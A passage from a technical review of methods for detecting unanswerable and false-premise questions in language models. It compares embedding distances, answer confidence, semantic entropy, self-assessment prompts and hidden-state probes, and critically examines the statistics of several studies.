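A detector that knew which coordinate mattered could use it alone as the score. Take one unanswerable and one answerable question at random and subtract the second score from the first. The difference has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive. If $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, then

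$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.92$$

A distance-based detector adds up the squares of all 100 coordinates instead. For answerable questions, this squared distance from the mean averages 100 and has a variance of 200. For unanswerable ones, the shift raises the average by 2² to 104 and the variance to 216. The difference between a random unanswerable question and a random answerable one therefore has a mean of 4 and a variance of 416. Treating it as normally distributed, which is a good approximation with this many coordinates,

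$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{416}}\right) \approx 0.58$$

Both detectors use the same information, but the distance mixes it with random variation in 99 coordinates unrelated to answerability. If each detector may reject 5% of the answerable questions, the one that uses only the relevant coordinate catches about 64% of the unanswerable ones, and the one that uses distance catches about 9%.

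More coordinates make the dilution worse. With 1,000 coordinates and the same shift, the AUROC of the distance falls to about 0.53. Hidden states often have several thousand coordinates. With 100 coordinates, the shift would have to be about 5.7 instead of 2 to bring the AUROC back to 0.92.

Mahalanobis distance gives the same ranking in this example, because the coordinates are independent and all vary equally. It can correct for directions in which answerable questions vary a lot, but it can't identify the direction that separates them from unanswerable ones. Relative Mahalanobis distance could find that direction if the background set consisted of unanswerable questions. The two squared distances would then differ by $4x_1 - 4$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate, so the detector would return to an AUROC of 0.92. But this requires labelled unanswerable questions, which a developer could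 instead use to train a probe to find the direction.

Real embeddings are messier than this, but Li, Lu and colleagues, whose critique of out-of-distribution detection came up earlier, measured the same kind of loss in image classifiers. They took networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and used Mahalanobis distance to detect images from other collections. They then used examples of the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions and discarded the rest, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. Nobody could have picked these directions in advance, because the ones that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on two others.

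They also give a one-dimensional example in which a better description of the familiar data makes a worse detector. Familiar data follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2. Measuring distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because the detector also flags familiar points far out on the negative side. A centre far to the left describes the familiar data very badly but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because distance from it increases from left to right.

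In other cases the features contained almost no information that distinguished unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. For a small network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks, Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Language models learn from much more varied data, so they are less likely to lack the relevant features. Dilution seems the more likely problem for false-premise questions, though the image results are not enough to confirm this.

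### A test on matched pairs

In *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, Du (2026) tested cosine distance on matched pairs of questions about mathematics, code and facts. In mathematics, "What is the next prime number after 29?" is paired with "What is the next prime number after the largest prime number?" In code, a question about the Python expression `max([3, 1, 4, 1, 5])` is paired with one about `max([])`, which produces an error because an empty list has no maximum. In the factual set, a question about the currency of Japan is paired with one about the currency of Atlantis.

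Du used Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters each. For each question, Du averaged the last layer's hidden states over the tokens, subtracted an overall average, and measured the cosine distance to the centroid of the answerable questions of the same kind. The model does not have to write an answer first, so a system could use this distance to decide whether to abstain.

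Two other methods, used for comparison, examine the model's output. Self-consistency generates five answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a warning. The refusal check searches a single answer for words such as "undefined" or "cannot". The ranges below cover the three models. The gap is the average distance of the unanswerable questions minus that of the answerable ones.

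| | Mathematics | Code | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Gap in cosine distance | 0.37–0.39 | 0.29–0.41 | 0.06–0.10 |
| p-value of the gap | below 0.0001 | 0.008–0.16 | 0.36–0.57 |
| AUROC, cosine distance | 0.78–0.84 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.66–0.71 |
| AUROC, self-consistency | 0.30–0.62 | 0.37–0.50 | 0.00–0.47 |
| AUROC, refusal words | 0.63–0.73 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.55–0.75 |

To get the p-values, Du shuffled the labels "answerable" and "unanswerable" 5,000 times, recomputed the centroid each time, and counted how often the shuffled labels gave a gap at least as large as the real one.

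Self-consistency did badly because the models tended to repeat themselves. If a model makes up the same number five times, its answers agree perfectly. The 0.00 for Qwen on factual questions means every unanswerable question produced less disagreement than every answerable one. Du attributes this to Qwen's consistent, refusal-like replies. The method measured disagreement on these questions by how many words the answers shared, so five refusals in the same words would count as more consistent than five differently worded correct answers. This was a simple version of the method, and Du notes that comparing the answers by meaning might do better.

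#### What the distance responds to in mathematics

Cosine distance clearly separates the two classes in mathematics, but differences in wording may explain this. Du intended each pair to have the same structure and about the same length. Yet "What is 17 multiplied by 19?" is paired with "What is 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter?", which is longer and sounds partly like an astronomy question. Other unanswerable questions replace a numeral with a phrase such as "the largest prime number" or "from 1 to infinity". In all three models, 19 of the 50 unanswerable mathematics questions were closer to the factual centroid than to the mathematical one.

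The gap was also largest in the early layers. In a smaller run with 20 pairs, it peaked between layers 2 and 5, depending on the model, and fell by about half by the last layer. Early layers have done little to combine the words of a question into a meaning, so a difference in vocabulary explains this pattern at least as well as Du's conclusion that models represent answerability early. Du acknowledges that the unanswerable questions may have unusual wording and proposes controlling for it in later work. A bag-of-words classifier, like the one Wagner ran on CREPE, would be a quick check.

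Even if the signal is real, a detector using it would miss many bad questions at a tolerable over-rejection rate. Du does not report over-rejection, but if the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would catch about a third of the unanswerable questions while rejecting 5% of the answerable ones.

A large distance also did not determine how the model responded. The question about the prime after the largest prime and one about the value of π for a square were far from the centroid in both Llama and Qwen. Qwen refused to answer them, and Llama made up answers.

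#### Whether factual questions really show no signal

The factual pairs most resemble the false-premise and fabricated-entity questions of the earlier sections, so their lack of a gap matters most. Du argues that a shortage of data does not explain this result, because ten pairs were enough to detect the effect in mathematics.

The number of pairs a test needs depends on the size of the effect. The gap in mathematics was more than one standard deviation. With ten questions of each class, a standard one-sided test would detect a gap of that size more than 80% of the time, but a gap of half a standard deviation only about 30% of the time. Detecting the smaller gap reliably would take about fifty pairs. Likewise, an AUROC of 0.70 from ten questions of each class has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.93, which includes both chance performance and excellent detection. The ten pairs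 also mix future events, nonexistent places and counterfactual premises, so there are only a few of each.

The AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.71 don't prove that even a weak signal exists, because each answerable question is part of the centroid from which Du measures its distance. With ten questions in the average, a tenth of the centroid comes from the question itself, which makes the question look closer. The unanswerable questions aren't part of the centroid, so their distances aren't reduced in this way.

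The size of the advantage is easy to estimate if all embeddings have the same length. Let $c$ be the average cosine similarity between the $n$ answerable questions and their centroid. If the unanswerable questions came from exactly the same distribution, the expected gap would still be

$$\frac{1 - c^2}{(n-1)\,c}$$

For Llama, $c$ is 0.674 and $n$ is 10, which gives 0.09. The other two models give about 0.08. The observed gaps were 0.08 for Llama, 0.06 for Qwen and 0.10 for Mistral. The shuffling test allows for this advantage because it recomputes the centroid after each shuffle, so the p-values are close to 0.5 even though every gap is positive. The AUROCs are not corrected for it.

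However, the estimate could be too high because it assumes that the Atlantis question is no closer to the question about Japan's currency than to any other factual question. If paired questions are closer to each other, as seems likely, then including the Japan question in the centroid also brings the centroid closer to the Atlantis question, and the results could include a small real signal. The experiment therefore does not measure the signal for factual questions. A better version would use more pairs and measure each answerable question's distance from the centroid of the others. Du also notes that the factual result comes from one formula and one layer, so another way of reading the hidden states might find a signal.

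The code results have a related problem. Du processed the code questions separately and subtracted the average of all 60, of which 30 were answerable and 30 unanswerable. This forces the averages of the two classes to be exact opposites, so answerable questions will tend to be closer to their own centroid even if the labels are random. With embeddings of equal length, random labels would produce a typical gap of $2/\sqrt{59}$, or about 0.26. The gaps for Llama and Mistral were not much larger, at 0.31 and 0.29, so their AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.80 are weak evidence. Qwen's gap of 0.41 is harder to explain by chance. The same objection does not undermine the mathematics result, because shuffling the labels rarely produced a gap close to the real one.

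### Off-topic questions and small edits

Distance works much better when the bad questions are on an entirely different topic from the ordinary ones. *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how to flag questions that a document collection can't help answer, in systems that look up passages in the collection and give them to a language model along with the user's question.

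Their detector computes a nearest-neighbour score by comparing a question's embedding with those of passages in the collection, then ranks it among the scores of questions known to suit the collection. It flags the new question if no more than 5% of those questions score as badly. This rule directly sets the over-rejection rate at about 5%, as long as new questions resemble the ones used for calibration. When no suitable questions were available, a language model could write some from the passages. These worked nearly as well for catching questions on unrelated subjects, but they did not guarantee the 5% rate.

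In one experiment, the collection was 18 medical textbooks, and the suitable questions came from American medical licensing exams. The table gives the AUROC for separating these questions from four other sets.

| Other questions | Average similarity to 32 nearest passages | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | over 0.99 | 0.72 |
| General web searches | over 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Indian medical entrance exams | 0.95 | 0.77 |
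| Medical questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that Mahalanobis distance did worse because the sample was small and density is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The nearest-neighbour scores detected questions from other fields very well but became less accurate as the subject came closer. With a collection of biomedical abstracts, the scores separated two sets of biomedical research questions with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.66. The labels may explain some of that drop, because the researchers treated every question from the second set as outside the collection, but the abstracts could well answer some of them.

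Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test false premises or fabricated entities, and their results give little reason to expect the detector to work on them. "Why does insulin raise blood sugar?" has a false premise, because insulin lowers it, but the nearest passages in a medical textbook would still be about insulin and blood sugar. Every unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 had to be relevant to its passage, which rules out the cue this detector uses.

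An older study shows the same contrast between a change of subject and a small edit. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, the 2021 work by Arora and colleagues that separates background shift from semantic shift, measured familiarity with perplexity instead of an embedding distance. Perplexity is low when a language model finds a text predictable. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$,

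$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Arora and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, further on the familiar texts and flagged inputs with high perplexity. They compared this with the confidence of a separate classifier, meaning the probability that it gave to its preferred label.

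Perplexity detected background shift better than confidence did. It separated one set of film reviews from reviews of local businesses with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.58 for confidence. It was worse at detecting semantic shift, scoring 0.60 to confidence's 0.79 when the familiar texts were news stories in five categories and the unfamiliar ones were stories in other categories. This looks like another case of dilution, because perplexity responds to everything in a text, including features unrelated to its category.

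Small edits were even harder to detect. In one test, people had made minimal changes to film reviews to turn positive reviews negative or negative ones positive. Perplexity separated the edited reviews from the originals with an AUROC of only 0.54, and confidence reached 0.64. A bag-of-words classifier trained on examples of both reached 0.78, so the wording did contain differences that could help tell them apart.

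Another test used pairs of sentences in which the second nearly repeated the first but replaced a word with its antonym. The perplexity detector's AUROC was 0.045, meaning the altered pairs almost always looked more familiar than ordinary ones. The first sentence made the second easy to predict, despite the changed word. Many unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 also repeat a sentence from the passage with one detail changed, so a perplexity score computed over the passage and question together might rank them as especially safe.

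### Measuring the answer instead of the question

A detector can also check whether the embedding of the model's answer is unusual. This might help if a model that accepts a false premise writes something unlike its normal answers.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested embedding distance on eleven datasets with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They measured how much the remaining answers improve as a system rejects the most suspect ones first, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and a variant that first reduces the number of dimensions mostly scored about 0 or below. The exception was GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, where they were of some use but did no better than the probability the model gave its answer.

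These methods averaged the hidden states over the whole answer before measuring the distance. Vazhentsev and colleagues did better by measuring a distance for each token and then averaging the distances, which keeps the averaging from hiding a single unusual token. Building the reference set only from correct or nearly correct answers also helped. This improved the score by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets, one of them TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

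Their strongest versions used a regression trained on the distances from all layers, and some also used the probability of the answer. One such version scored 0.35 on TruthfulQA with Llama, compared with 0.28 for answer probability alone. When the researchers trained it on other datasets, its score fell to 0.12. The regression had learned from graded answers which distances mattered, so it no longer measured only familiarity, and part of what it had learned did not carry over to TruthfulQA.

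Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks with three small models released in 2023. One task asked about nonexistent things and tested whether a high score went with the model accepting the false premise instead of abstaining. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version each ranked among the five worst scores in ten of the twelve combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a made-up answer comes from the same model as a correct one, so its embedding need not be unusual. An invented history of Oudervelde, which doesn't exist, would probably read much like a real history of Oudenaarde.

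This result concerns a model's answers, and a distance measured on the questions could behave differently. Every question in that task named something that did not exist, so the task included no sound questions to separate them from.

None of these studies measured Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance on CREPE, FalseQA or SQuAD 2.0, so the expectation that these scores would fail there is an inference from how they work and from related tests. FalseQA would probably be the easiest of the three for these scores because its premises are absurd.

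## What answer confidence and self-assessment reveal

Some detectors measure uncertainty in the model's answer, whereas distance-based detectors check for unfamiliar text. The theory is that a model will be less confident when a question has no true answer. Wagner calls measuring uncertainty the dominant approach to abstention. It needs no reference set, and its simplest versions need almost no computation beyond generating the answer.

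### Confidence from token probabilities

Some systems answer by choosing a phrase from a passage. They give every candidate phrase a probability, and the simplest confidence score is the highest one, which Kamath and colleagues call MaxProb:

$$c(x) = \max_{y \in Y(x)} f(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question with its passage, $Y(x)$ is the set of phrases in the passage, and $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the phrase $y$. The system abstains if $c(x)$ falls below a threshold.

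A language model that writes its own answer has no list of candidates. It produces tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ one at a time, each with a probability that depends on the question and the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Averaging their logarithms gives the mean token log-probability:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

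If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the whole-answer probability is 0.68 and the mean log-probability is −0.13. A twelve-token answer with the same mean would have a whole-answer probability of 0.22. Whole-answer probability therefore penalises long answers in a way that mean log-probability does not, which matters for one of the results below.

### Confidence from repeated answers

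Token probabilities can understate confidence when an answer has many possible wordings. "1898" and "It was in 1898" mean the same thing, but they compete for probability. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), following a procedure by Farquhar and colleagues, has the model write five answers with some randomness. A second model judges whether one text follows from another, and two answers belong to the same cluster if each follows from the other. If cluster $c$ has probability $p_c$, which can simply be its share of the answers, then

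$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Five answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. Suppose a model is asked five times which river runs through the invented town of Oudervelde, and gives the Scheldt three times, the Lys once and the Dender once. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.37 bits. A system could abstain whenever the entropy exceeds, say, 1 bit.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which sampling seems to reveal doubt that token probabilities missed. A small model answered a multiple-choice question with "D", and its token probabilities showed no uncertainty. Five samples then came out as D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.92 bits, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered it correctly. But a model that gives "D" a probability close to 1 should produce "D" nearly every time. The samples presumably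 came from a different prompt or more random settings, so the example is better evidence that the answer was sensitive to those settings than that the model had hidden doubt.

### Asking the model

A developer can also ask the model whether it can answer a question, or whether the answer it gave is true. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a score for each. The developer measures P(IK), short for "probability that I know", before the model answers. In Wagner's version, the prompt is "Can you correctly answer the following question?" and the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". P(True) is the probability the model gives to its own answer being true when shown the question and that answer.

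Unlike those two prompts, a premise check mentions assumptions. Wagner's version is "Does the following question rest on a false or mistaken premise?" Some developers also ask the model to state its confidence as a number out of 100.

### Why a false premise can leave these signals unchanged

The probabilities in the formulas above are all conditional on the question, $x$. They measure how well an answer fits the question, not whether the question's premise is true. "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" calls for a year, and a model that strongly associates Curie's discoveries with 1898 may give that year a high probability and write it five times out of five. If asked whether 1898 is correct, the model may say yes, because it would be relying on the same association.

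Probabilities also compare candidates only with one another. Suppose a reading system gives three phrases raw scores of 9, 5 and 4. It converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the best phrase gets

$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+e^{5}+e^{4}} \approx 0.98$$

Scores of 4, 0 and −1 also give 0.98, although every phrase now fits the question less well. "Bald Eagle Protection Act" can therefore get high confidence as the name of the 1937 treaty without being a good answer, as long as every other phrase in the passage scores much lower.

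*Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the same objection to semantic entropy. A model's probabilities show how likely a response is relative to its other possible responses, so the entropy is zero whenever all the samples make the same mistake. In some datasets, nearly half of the responses on which all samples agreed were wrong.

A false premise can even remove a reason for doubt by supplying information the question lacks. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a word problem that did not include a price. When researchers asked, "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When they instead wrote that Jones sells each item for $3, an invented price, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42. A reader could defend this answer by taking "given that" to mean "suppose that", but could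 not defend in the same way the replies to questions about SQuAD passages in which models introduced the invented premise with "The passage states".

The way a question introduces a falsehood also seems to affect how often a model answers incorrectly. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on falsehoods about 25 facts, each framed in five ways. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts incorrectly, and 18 of those errors came from the 25 prompts that presupposed the falsehood. The test covered only one model and a small set of facts, but the imbalance is too large to attribute to chance.

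### Better at predicting errors, but not at spotting unanswerable questions

Kamath and colleagues demonstrated the problem early and clearly in 2020. They trained BERT on the original SQuAD and tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and another dataset, such as trivia or questions about news articles. Every question was answerable. The task was to answer as many as possible while keeping accuracy high.

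MaxProb was too high on the unfamiliar questions. When it was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on the other datasets. The researchers therefore trained a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is correct. It used the five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Half of its training examples came from SQuAD and half from another dataset, with none from the unfamiliar datasets used in the test.

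When 80% of its answers had to be correct, the system could answer 48% of the questions using MaxProb and 56% using the calibrator, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets. A perfect ranking of the model's answers would have let it answer 75%. When the calibrator was not given the model's probabilities, the system could answer only 25%, so the model's confidence contained useful information about its errors.

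Kamath and colleagues then applied both scores to 4,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of them unanswerable. They counted a question as unanswerable if its score fell below a threshold chosen to give the best result.

| Method | Exact match on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Always abstain | 48.9 |
| MaxProb | 53.1 |
| Calibrator | 54.0 |

Exact match is the percentage of questions that the system either answers correctly, word for word, or correctly abstains from answering. The model answered about 81% of ordinary SQuAD questions correctly, so it would have scored about 90 if it had detected every unanswerable question. That is roughly 41 points more than it would have scored by always abstaining. The calibrator scored only 5 points more than always abstaining, and less than 1 point more than MaxProb.

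The base model had never seen an unanswerable question in training and had to choose a phrase every time, because it had no way to say "no answer". The experiment therefore shows that such a model's confidence is a poor guide to answerability, but not that training couldn't help. Kamath and colleagues also trained a version on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, and this barely improved abstention on the mixtures of answerable questions. Recognising unanswerable questions and predicting one's own errors seem to be largely separate skills.

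### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions look alike

Wagner's 2026 study, the source of the bag-of-words test described earlier, measured both skills on the same questions. It used five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered every question once, in at most 24 tokens. Wagner recorded the mean token log-probability and the entropy of the first token's distribution, then trained a small classifier on these two numbers for each task.

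The table gives AUROCs on SelfAware, the benchmark whose unanswerable questions are often philosophical. The first column of scores is for separating correct from incorrect answers to answerable questions, and the others are for separating answerable from unanswerable questions.

| Model | Correct vs. incorrect, trained on confidence | Answerability, trained on confidence | Answerability, P(IK) | Answerability, P(True) |
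|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Confidence predicted errors fairly well in four of the five models but predicted answerability much less well. In Wagner's averages, Gemma's standardised confidence was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for incorrect ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. Across the five models, average confidence was 0.82 to 1.03 standard deviations higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Incorrect answers and answers to unanswerable questions differed by at most about a third of a standard deviation, and in three models confidence was higher for the unanswerable questions.

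A threshold on confidence therefore has to reject many good answers to keep out the unanswerable questions. Wagner looked for thresholds that would, with 90% statistical confidence, let through at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of the incorrect answers. Thresholds on confidence alone met both limits in three models, keeping 1 of 8, 3 of 11 and 5 of 16 correct answers in the test sets. These counts are too small to give precise shares, but all three shares are low.

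The weak scores for answerability partly reflect the models' low accuracy. They answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, so most of their answers to those questions also had low confidence. At Gemma's accuracy of 28%, average confidence works out to about 0.05 for answerable questions, compared with −0.05 for unanswerable ones. If Gemma had been right 90% of the time and the other averages had stayed the same, its average confidence for answerable questions would have been 0.67. A more accurate model could therefore separate the two classes better by confidence, unless its answers to unanswerable questions also became more confident.

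P(IK) did better than answer confidence in Gemma and Llama but about the same in the Qwen models. Even Gemma's 0.88 is barely above the bag-of-words classifier's 0.87 on the same benchmark.

### False premises in real questions

Wagner tested the same signals on CREPE, the set of questions from Reddit's ELI5 forum on which the bag-of-words classifier scored only 0.59. The table gives the AUROCs for separating questions with a false premise from sound ones.

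| Signal | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, untrained | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Confidence, trained | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Premise check | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

With about 250 test questions in each class, sampling error alone could move each score by about 0.05 in either direction. Most of the confidence scores are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and training the classifier hardly changed them. The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as they answered sound ones.

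The premise check reached 0.64 to 0.67 in four models, slightly better than the bag-of-words classifier. In Qwen2.5 3B it fell below chance because that model classified nearly every question as sound. The other models also tended to classify questions as sound. Qwen2.5 7B gave an average probability of 0.93 that the premise was sound when it was, and 0.84 when it was false. A system that flagged only the questions for which the model output "yes, there is a false premise" would miss most false premises, so a developer would need labelled examples to find a useful threshold near the top of the scale.

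Even with the best threshold, a detector with an AUROC of 0.66 does not catch many false premises. If its scores for sound and false-premise questions followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 14% of the false premises while rejecting 5% of the sound questions. If it rejected 20% of the sound questions, it would catch about 40% of the false premises.

The results may be weak partly because a premise check requires the model to do two tasks: work out what the question assumes, then decide whether the assumption is true. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, found that adapted question-answering systems were moderately good at the first task but struggled with the second. Wagner's prompt requires the model to do both and answer in a single word.

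The format may also have hurt the confidence scores. ELI5 questions ask for explanations, and a model that must answer in a few words has little room to show uncertainty or correct the premise partway through. All five models are also small, and Wagner notes that larger ones may be better at judging themselves. Confidence still works on some kinds of bad question. In Gemma, it separated questions about made-up countries from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 0.90, which Wagner attributes to the model's uncertainty over the invented names.

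### Tests of semantic entropy

Wagner did not test semantic entropy because it requires several answers per question and his procedure used only one. Two other studies come close to testing it on false premises.

*The Confidence Manifold* used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, though not all of them have a false premise. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. With natural logarithms, the maximum for five answers is 1.61, so the sampled answers nearly always agreed with each other, even when they were wrong. A model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it as consistently as a fact. Semantic entropy separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.58.

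In their test on nonexistent things, Agnimo and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy and other scores separated replies that accepted the false premise from replies that rejected it. The three models accepted it in 83% to 96% of their replies. Semantic entropy, based on ten samples, had an average AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.68 for separating correct from incorrect answers to ordinary short questions.

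Some simpler scores on the same task gave a more revealing result.

| Score | Average AUROC, three models |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the reply | 0.70 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 |
| Mean token log-probability | 0.43 |
| P(True) | 0.42 |

The probability of the whole answer may seem useful almost entirely because it reflects length. The mean token log-probability, which uses the same token probabilities but divides by length, scores below chance, while counting tokens alone scores 0.70. Replies that accepted the premise were probably longer than refusals. P(True) also tended to favour the wrong replies, possibly because "I am not aware of any such town" is an odd thing to call true or false, while an invented history reads like an ordinary correct answer.

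Semantic entropy could still be a good detector in practice despite its AUROC of 0.58 here, because this task had no sound questions. Entropy might be high for nearly every question about a nonexistent thing, whether or not the model accepts the premise, and low for sound questions. Neither study tested semantic entropy on matched pairs of sound and false-premise questions.

### An audit of an on-device model

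Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, examined a model with about 3 billion parameters that works without a server. Apple provides it to outside developers for use in apps. Developers can't see its token probabilities, so they have to rely on its text and the confidence it states.

The researchers gave the model 110 questions with false premises, including questions about things that do not exist, and 150 sound questions as controls. The model invented an answer to 76 of the 110 (69.1%), each time stating a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. It abstained or challenged the premise on the other 34. It wrongly refused only 1 of the 150 controls (0.7%).

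These refusals are more selective than the signals in Wagner's study. The model caught 31% of the false premises while rejecting under 1% of the sound questions, whereas a detector with an AUROC of 0.66 would catch about 14% at a 5% over-rejection rate. The questions were different and may have been easier, so the comparison doesn't establish that the model is better at detecting false premises. Still, its refusals show that a system can respond correctly to some bad questions even when its confidence score is useless. Three other small models did better, inventing answers to 7–26% of the same false-premise questions.

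On ordinary factual questions, stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and was close to useless for separating correct from incorrect answers (AUROC 0.47). Pandey and colleagues also trained a classifier on 15 features that a user could observe, such as length, hedging and stated confidence, but it separated confident correct answers from confident incorrect ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. This result is mainly about ordinary mistakes, because just 108 of the 2,161 incorrect answers came from false-premise questions.

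Comparing repeated answers worked much better. The researchers generated five answers to each question and had the system abstain if the answers disagreed too much. On 76 false-premise questions, the share that received a confidently invented answer fell from 75.0% to 2.6%.

The same method also rejected 72% of a separate set of 103 sound factual questions. Many of the rejected answers would have been wrong, because the model was right on only 43% of the questions without the filter. But the reported percentages imply that the filter also reduced the number of correct answers from about 44 to 24. Pandey and colleagues note that developers can adjust the threshold, which would let through more correct answers but also more invented ones.

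This success seems to conflict with Du's matched-pair test, where disagreement among five answers was often worse than guessing. Scoring explains part of the difference, because repeated refusals counted against Du's method, while the audit counts them as successful abstentions.

The type of question probably matters too. A model asked for the founding date of a nonexistent town has no particular date to recall, so it may invent a different one each time. If it is asked when Curie discovered uranium, it can recall the date of her real discoveries and may give that every time. Sampling should therefore catch more questions about fabricated entities than questions whose false premise closely resembles a fact, but the audit does not report the two kinds separately.

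## Reading answerability from a model's hidden states

A probe learns from labelled examples which differences in the hidden state matter, whereas distance-based detectors count every difference from the reference set and answer confidence does not test the premise. To build one, a developer collects questions with known labels, records the model's hidden state for each, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates, the classifier would need to find the one coordinate that separates the two classes.

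Most probes for answerability use logistic regression. For a hidden state $h$, the probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

which estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable. Training sets the weights $w$, one for each coordinate, and the constant $b$. The language model itself doesn't change, and it has to do little more than read the prompt, so a system can abstain before writing an answer.

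### Unanswerable questions that models answer anyway

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's hidden states indicate that a question is unanswerable even when the model answers it. They used three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters and three sets of questions about passages: SQuAD 2.0 and the curated versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue. For each model and dataset, they trained a logistic regression on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the last layer's hidden state for the first token of the reply.

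The table compares the probes with the models' own behaviour. F1 here is a score for classification, not the word-overlap score used for SQuAD answers. It is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable and recall $R$ is the share of unanswerable questions that the detector flags. The last row gives the score for flagging every question, calculated from the sizes of the test sets.

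| F1 on unanswerable questions | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own abstentions | 37–46 | 6–22 | 7–17 |
| Own abstentions, with a hint in the prompt | 85–92 | 84–86 | 54–75 |
| Probe, no hint | 83–90 | 86–87 | 76–78 |
| Flag everything | 67 | 82 | 57 |

Without a hint, the models answered most of the unanswerable questions, but a simple probe could identify many of them from the hidden states. The evidence is strongest for SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. On Natural Questions, about 69% of the test questions were unanswerable, so a detector that flags every question as unanswerable would score only a few points below the probe.

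The hint was an instruction on what to reply if the passage did not contain the answer. It raised the models' own abstentions to about the level of the probe on two of the three datasets, but it also lowered their F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3%.

As a control, Slobodkin and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the first layer, where a token's hidden state does not yet depend on the surrounding text. It scored between 15 and 48, so the signal in the last layer must come from the model's processing of the passage and question. But the control doesn't rule out vocabulary cues, because the first-layer state of a single reply token contains none of the question's words. A bag-of-words classifier would have tested for those cues better.

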